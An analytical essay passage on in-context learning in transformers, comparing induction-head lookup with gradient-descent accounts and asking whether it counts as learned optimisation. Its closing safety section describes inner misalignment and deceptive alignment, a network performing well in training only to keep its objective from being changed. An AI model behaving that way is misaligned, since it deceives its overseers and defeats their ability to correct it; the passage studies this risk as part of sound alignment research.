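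The trained networks spread their attention over all the matches instead of concentrating on the latest. Some of them also had a marker at the start of the sequence. Attention to this marker adds a constant to every token's count, so with five possible tokens and a constant of 1, B and D get probabilities of 2/7 each and the other three tokens get 1/7 each. This is exactly the Bayesian answer when the next-token probabilities for each context are independent and every possible set of them is equally likely beforehand. In such sequences the rule never changes, so an old successor is as informative as a recent one and pooling them is the best strategy. The experiment therefore shows that induction heads pool successors when pooling is right, but it doesn't test what they do when the latest successor should replace the others.

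Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested pretrained language models on prompts that repeated one token many times among random ones, with a different successor each time, and ended with that token. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, the next-token probabilities peaked at every earlier successor. An update that fully corrected the prediction after each token-successor pair would leave a peak only at the last successor. Mistral gave higher probabilities to later successors, while Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads, gave higher probabilities to early ones.

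Partial correction could explain Mistral's pattern, since the half correction in the table gives D twice the weight of B. But a lookup can also favour recent matches if its scores depend on position. If the later match scores 3 points higher, softmax gives it 95% of the weight without computing any error. Varying the text after the first pair could distinguish these explanations. Correction weakens B only when A occurs again with another successor, whereas a preference for recent positions weakens it as the distance grows.

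Bajaj and colleagues also removed between 1 and 100 induction heads from each of the four transformers. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this lowered the average probability of the successors more than removing random heads did. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.0002, because the random tokens had low probabilities to begin with, but they still connect the peaks to induction heads.

In a second experiment, five three-token sequences such as "X A M" shared the same middle token, and the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one of them. The transformers usually ranked the correct third token highest but also gave some probability to the third tokens of the other four sequences. D'Angelo's formula predicts this, because the correct sequence matches the end of the prompt on two tokens and the others match on only one. Removing induction heads often spread the probability more evenly over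 the five third tokens.

Overwriting would be useful when a prompt contains updates. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 language models lists that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as a style of visual art, and asked for the latest value of each. That value should be easy to find because it is always the last one listed for its category, as *Unable to Forget* (2025) points out about a similar task. But accuracy fell from 94% with three assignments per category to 3% with 300. Of all errors on this question, including some from 15 further models, 56% were earlier values of the same category.

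A lookup that weighted all the values equally and picked one would be right a third of the time with three assignments and 0.3% of the time with 300. The models did better than that, so they must use some information about order, but they did far worse than a system that overwrites earlier values. All 39 models scored higher overall when asked for the first value than for the last, although the two scores were close for Claude 4.5 Opus. Chattaraj and Raj tested whole models following an instruction and did not test which heads were responsible.

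In transformers trained on regression, old examples also continue to affect predictions after the function changes. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, switched from a linear function to a quadratic one in the middle of a prompt. Predictions for the quadratic function were worse when more linear examples came first, and each further quadratic example helped less than the one before. This fits any method that uses all the examples together, whether by lookup or by repeated gradient steps. The training prompts never contained a switch, so the networks were never trained to discard earlier examples.

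### What would separate the two accounts

Induction heads and one-step gradient descent both store pairs and read them out by similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence with kernel smoothing but argue that it comes from looking at a single layer. In their deeper networks, each layer subtracts the model's current predictions from the stored targets, so later layers work on the remaining error. Testing whether later layers correct the errors of earlier ones would therefore distinguish gradient descent from lookup.

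Better predictions in later layers aren't enough to show that a transformer is doing gradient descent. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network whose early attention layers compute powers of the input ($x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) and whose last layer does the whole regression at once. The early layers improve the keys, and no layer corrects another's prediction. A language model could similarly use its early layers to build better representations of cats and dogs, then look up the answer once.

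A head that opposes a copied answer isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the next token in repeated random sequences, where copying gives the right answer.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also finds that unexpected sentence structures have a stronger influence, the effect Zhou and colleagues studied. Bayesian inference would produce this effect, but a lookup that stores every pair at full strength wouldn't.

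For the text "dog Rex … cat Tom … cat", the two accounts predict different stored values. Under gradient descent, an early layer predicts Tom + 0.6 Rex for the first "cat", and the value stored for the cat–Tom pair changes from Tom to the remaining error, −0.6 Rex. A later head reads this error and removes Rex from the answer. In a lookup, the stored value remains Tom. Researchers have yet to find a stored error like this in a pretrained language model. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced for labelling sentences looks more like a lookup, because its slots hold the labels themselves and the components that read the slots copy them.

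## Whether in-context learning counts as learned optimisation

Correcting a prediction over several layers resembles optimisation, and looking up a stored label doesn't, even when both give the same answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimisation, similarly defines an optimiser by how it works internally. Under its definition, an optimiser searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Learned optimisation occurs when training produces a network that does this.

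Under this definition, behaviour alone can't establish whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the searching. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training an image classifier involves searching for weights that give few errors, but the trained classifier does not generally search for anything.

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score, which could be described as a search through classes. If that doesn't make it an optimiser, the definition must require more than choosing the highest of a few scores. Presumably the system has to try out candidates and evaluate them, as a chess program does when it looks ahead at possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues don't say exactly where the line falls, and they concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser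 exists. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define and mentioned alternatives such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, many RL² agents could probably be called optimisers without looking inside them.

Hubinger and colleagues judge RL² less strictly than their definition requires. They describe it, together with the parallel work at DeepMind, as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. In a footnote they go further and say that work such as Duan's demonstrates that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. However, the evidence was behavioural, since it showed that the networks adapted to new environments with their weights frozen.

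### Applying the definition to four systems

| System | Candidates | Objective | Where the network represents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² agent trained on bandits | Arms, or plans for the remaining pulls | Expected reward | Unknown |
| Regression transformer | Weights of a small linear model | Squared error on the examples | In one linear layer, only as a gradient; in deeper networks, unknown |
| Induction head | Earlier positions in the text | Match with the current token | Query and key matrices |
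| Language model with labelled examples | Earlier examples, or known tasks | Match with the question, or fit to the prompt | Partly in reader heads, otherwise unknown |

In the two-armed bandit with four pulls, each pull has four possible results, since the agent can pull either arm and that arm may or may not pay. The agent may have to choose an arm after any of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible histories. A table that lists the best arm for each history plays perfectly without searching during the trial, because whoever filled it in did the searching beforehand. A planner would search during the trial. After one win and one loss on the left arm, for example, it would work out that pulling right is worth 1.083 and pulling left 1.05. The table and the planner make the same choice after every history, so we could not tell them apart from their choices in this game.

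With 50 arms and 500 pulls, no network could store such a table. But a network could keep running totals and use them to compute one number per arm, such as the average payoff plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. This seems similar to how the classifier computes a score for each class. An RL² agent would clearly count as a learned optimiser if it compared possible continuations of the trial, but neither Duan et al. nor Wang et al. looked inside the network for such a comparison.

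Regression transformers are better candidates for learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because they search for weights that do well on an objective. A transformer that takes several gradient steps on its prompt would therefore qualify. Given the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), it would pass through $W = 1$, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. It would calculate the gradient from the errors $y_i - Wx_i$, without computing the loss itself. A network could also reach $W = 2$ without trying any other value, by dividing $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ by $\sum x_i^2 = 5$. The rate at which GPT-2-type transformers improve from layer to layer suggests an iterative method, but researchers have not identified the steps. A single layer that takes one step from zero tries only one candidate, and its result is the same as that of a similarity-weighted lookup, so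 it is a search only in a loose sense.

The mesa-layer's built-in solver doesn't count as learned. Hubinger and colleagues likewise call TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in tree search, an optimiser by design.

An induction head searches in the everyday sense, but it doesn't evaluate its possible outputs. Its score for a position depends only on that position's record of the preceding token, not on the token it will copy. In "fox jar elm fox", an ideal induction head would give position 2 the same score if the token there were "owl" instead of "jar". Counting this as optimisation would mean also counting looking up a word in a dictionary.

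The circuit that Gao and Gao traced for labelling sentences works in much the same way, except that it matches classes instead of tokens. If a language model instead infers which known task it faces, it comes closer to the definition, because the candidates are tasks and the score is how well each one fits the prompt. Gibson's small networks did something like this, but they seem to have held a probability for each known Markov chain, as a classifier holds a score for each class, and they showed no sign of trying out one chain after another. The experiments with function vectors show that a vector can select a task, but they likewise don't show that the model arrived at it by testing rules on the examples.

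### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect learned optimisation, based on the diversity of the training tasks. They measure optimisation power in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose that training has $P$ bits to spend and that the network will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning a separate policy for each situation. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a network that applies $x$ bits itself in whatever situation it meets. The best choice is

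$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

For example, suppose $f(x) = 100x$. Each bit that the network can apply for itself takes $100/N$ bits of tuning away from each situation and adds one bit back. Training therefore does better by tuning when $N$ is below 100, and by producing a network that adapts when $N$ is above 100. The loss of tuning per situation is 10 bits with 10 situations, but only 0.1 bits with 1,000.

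This fits the experiments on task diversity by Kirsch and Raventós, in which networks memorised the tasks when trained on a few and learned a general procedure when trained on many. But the bits measure only how far a process narrows down the options. A network that keeps two running totals and divides one by the other narrows them just as far as a network that tests candidates one by one. The model therefore supports the view that diverse training produces adaptation, but it doesn't show whether the adaptation involves a search.

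Hubinger and colleagues also discuss other factors that affect whether a network learns to search. A preference for simple networks favours search, because a search procedure can encode a complicated policy compactly. For example, a short program can find a path through any maze, while the list of turns through one long maze takes many bits to write down. A limit on computing time favours ready-made rules, since searching takes many steps. The ability to store intermediate results favours search, because it gives the network more time to finish. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, which would seem to leave little room for a long search within one prediction. It has more room when it writes out its reasoning, because it can then read its own intermediate results.

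### The dispute over RL²

Conjecture expects to find RL² in nearly all reinforcement learning. It counts RL² as learned optimisation but doesn't consider it dangerous in itself. It worries about agents that have learned to search or plan, and gives three reasons to think that larger RL² agents will learn to do this.

One is that Guez and colleagues (2019) had trained agents that behaved as if they were planning, although little in their design pushed them towards it. Conjecture calls this weak evidence, because nobody had examined the agents' internals. Another is that the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, may itself implement something like RL². The reason that Conjecture finds most convincing comes from Ortega's result about averaging over tasks. It writes the result for actions instead of predictions:

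$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \int P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)\; P(\psi \mid h_t)\; d\psi$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, $\psi$ is the hidden facts about the task, such as the layout of a maze, and $a_t$ is the optimal action. An agent can't consider every possible $\psi$. Conjecture suggests it might take a small sample of likely ones, work out the best action in each by predicting consequences, and choose the action that does best across the sample. These steps look like planning.

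Conjecture notes that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once. It describes all three reasons as weak indications and says it is unclear what else planning would require. The bandit shows that this alternative is serious, because an arm's expected payoff is also an integral of this kind, but computing it as $(w+1)/(m+2)$ takes only two additions and a division.

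The formula also doesn't describe the best policy. Read literally, it selects each action with the probability that the action is best for the actual task, which bandit researchers call Thompson sampling. After one win and one loss on the left arm, the left arm is exactly as likely to be the better one as the untried right arm, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being pulled. The best policy always pulls the right arm, because the result will help with the final pull. The formula leaves out this benefit because it averages over what an agent would do if it already knew the task and so had nothing to learn from exploring.

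Any looking ahead must therefore happen inside the term $P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)$. Finding the best action only requires comparing two numbers in a bandit with known payoffs, but it may require searching for a route in a maze with a known layout. So Conjecture's argument is much more plausible for tasks that are still hard once the agent knows which task it has.

In 2020, critics raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of later work by the DeepMind group that compared such networks to the prefrontal cortex. They pointed out that when the payoffs are hidden and change from trial to trial, any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far in the trial. Reinforcement learning is supposed to find good policies, so elementary theory predicts that the network will explore and then settle on the better arm. This behaviour is almost no evidence that the weights encode a search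 algorithm.

Defenders gave two replies, neither of them strong. The first was that an RL² agent could hardly find its way out of mazes so reliably without some kind of search. But an agent can search a maze by moving through it, as a robot vacuum cleaner searches a room by bumping into the walls, and the definition requires a search inside the network, among candidates it hasn't yet acted on. The second was that Wang's network had shown a model-based pattern of choices, but Wang and colleagues had themselves cautioned that a model-free system could produce that pattern.

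Much of this dispute is about what "optimiser" means. Both sides accepted that the network adapts with its weights frozen, and the critics were willing to say that it had learned a learning algorithm. If an optimiser is anything that adapts well, nearly every capable agent is one, so calling RL² agents optimisers tells us very little. A narrower definition covers only networks that evaluate candidates against an objective, and good performance on bandits can't show that a network does this.

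The remaining question is whether some part of the network represents the objective separately from the habits that serve it. Researchers could test this by altering that part. Suppose they found activations in a maze agent that encode how desirable one room is, and reduced them. A planner should then avoid every route into the room, including routes it has never taken. A network that consists of habits has no such single variable, so the researchers would have to change its habits one at a time.

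### Learning from reward inside a prompt

Several recent experiments supply what pretraining on text lacks, by showing language models the results of their own attempts.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task repeatedly, with all its earlier responses and their numerical scores included in each new prompt. The prompts alternated between asking for a response unlike any so far and asking for the best response the model could produce given its highest-scoring attempts. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored the steps itself, so it had no outside check on whether a solution was right. The table gives the share of 100 problems that each method solved.

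| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with scores | 90% |
| The same, but the model decides when to explore | 84% |
| Independent attempts, with the best one chosen using the true answer | 49% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises its attempts in words) | 47% |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its attempts) | 44% |
| One attempt with long reasoning | 47% |
| One attempt with short reasoning | 6% |

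The methods with repeated attempts had 50 tries, and a problem counted as solved if any try so far was right. This measure favours variety as well as learning. A model that answers the same prompt 50 times may keep making the same mistakes, so an instruction to vary its answers would help even if the scores had no effect. But when Song and colleagues gave that instruction without scores, the model did significantly worse. Performance also fell when they replaced every score with zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. The scores therefore help, but always asking the model to build on its highest-scoring attempts worked about as well as the full method. A model can do that by reading the scores and varying the best attempt, which requires no reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activations.

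The paper reports that the method consistently beat Self-Refine and Reflexion on open models, but its figures are more mixed. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, the method solved 80.0% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 83.3% for Self-Refine. A more informative test asked the model to produce the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended. It couldn't have memorised these abstracts, so the score was its only information about their contents. With the method, the overlap between the model's output and the real text kept rising over 200 attempts, while independent attempts and Reflexion levelled off early.

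Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test", meaning that the process looks and behaves like reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-32B, they also found that attention to an earlier response correlated with its score in 597 of 2,048 attention heads (29%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. The heads may be responding to the scores or to the differences in quality that the scores reflect, and the researchers did not alter any heads to find out which.

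The set-up as a whole fits the definition of an optimiser. The responses are its candidates, the prompt lists each one with its score, and in each round the model looks for a better one. But the experimenters built the loop and told the model what to look for, so this optimiser was also designed rather than learned.

When nobody tells them how to explore, language models tend to explore too little. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated what training does about this. They took Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and trained them on bandits with five arms and 50 pulls. Some models learned from worked examples of a standard algorithm called UCB, which picks the arm with the highest value of

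$$\text{average payoff} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of pulls so far and $n$ is the number on that arm. Other models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the payoff, on how good the chosen arm really was, or simply on whether UCB would have chosen the same arm.

Suppose one arm has given a reward on 9 of 15 pulls and another has failed on its only pull. UCB assigns the first a value of about 0.82 and the second about 0.83, so it tries the second arm again. A greedy player never tries the second arm again because it compares only the average rewards.

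The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including in games six times as long as those in training and with other kinds of payoff. But Chen and colleagues found that much of the gain came from greedier play. The trained models were more likely than the original ones to stop exploring too early and fail badly. Even models rewarded only for agreeing with UCB became greedier than UCB and outperformed it.

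A simple explanation for this greedy behaviour may be that comparing averages is the easiest part of the UCB calculation, so an imperfect imitation of UCB tends to be greedy. One could also see an internal objective in it, a preference for quick payoffs that training did not specify, but this explanation is less simple. The experimenters' program also tracked the number of pulls and the average payoff for every arm and listed them in the prompt, so the model had only to choose. The models that learned from worked examples had to write out the value of each arm before choosing the highest. Their text therefore shows the candidates, the scores and the comparison, although the examples had taught them this procedure explicitly.

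The closest equivalent to RL² in a language model comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played three episodes of each task instance with the whole history in its context. The reward was the number of episodes it won, so it covered the whole series, as in RL². For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same games with a reward for single episodes. They then tested both on two games that neither had trained on, with 256 versions of each game.

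| Model | Success in third episode, Maze | Success in third episode, Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on series of three | 55% | 59% |

The model trained on series also improved from each episode to the next, which the other trained model did not do consistently. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model in general. The large gain on Mastermind is not very surprising, because Mastermind and Wordle both involve working out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. The maze is less like the training games, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement there, as well as most of the extra exploration. After failing in the first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in the second, compared with 4.1 for the model trained on single episodes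 and 4.7 for the model trained on series.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, the model fails twice to solve a maze. Before its third attempt, it writes that one earlier route got stuck and the other led into a loop, and it later turns in a direction it hasn't tried from that square. Nobody had told it to reflect on its failures. This is better evidence of search than anything in the bandit experiments, since the model considers alternatives before it acts. But this is a single example, and the text a model writes may not reflect how it makes its choice.

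Unlike these three experiments, Demircan and colleagues' study altered the model's activations, by switching off a temporal-difference feature in Llama 3 70B. That feature is the best candidate so far for part of an internal objective in a language model. But a system can use a temporal-difference error to update its expectations about reward without planning. The reward also came from a game in the prompt, so the feature provides little evidence about any goal that the model might carry from one prompt to the next.

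### What an internal objective would mean for safety

If researchers found a network that searches for ways to satisfy an internal objective, the main concern would be a hidden mismatch between that objective and the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things collect the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that aims for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. An agent that had memorised a series of turns would probably get lost, which is usually a less dangerous way to fail.

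Their second concern is that a search nobody intended could find extreme ways to satisfy its objective, well outside what the designers had in mind. Their worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the network performs well in training only because it expects that poor performance would lead training to change its objective. This would take far more than a search, because the network would also need an objective that depends on what happens to its weights later, a model of the training objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

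The inner optimiser that regression transformers may contain differs from this because its objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt. The specifics of that objective would last only as long as the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the examples, and the network will fit wrong ones as readily as right ones. That can cause harm, but the remedy is to control what goes into the prompt.

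In-context learning on its own is therefore no evidence that a model has goals, makes plans or conceals anything.

The absence of search would not make a model safe either, as Olsson and colleagues noted about long prompts. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. An agent with a simple habit of walking towards anything red would also go to the wrong place in the maze with blue doors, though it would be worse than a planner at getting around an unfamiliar obstacle.
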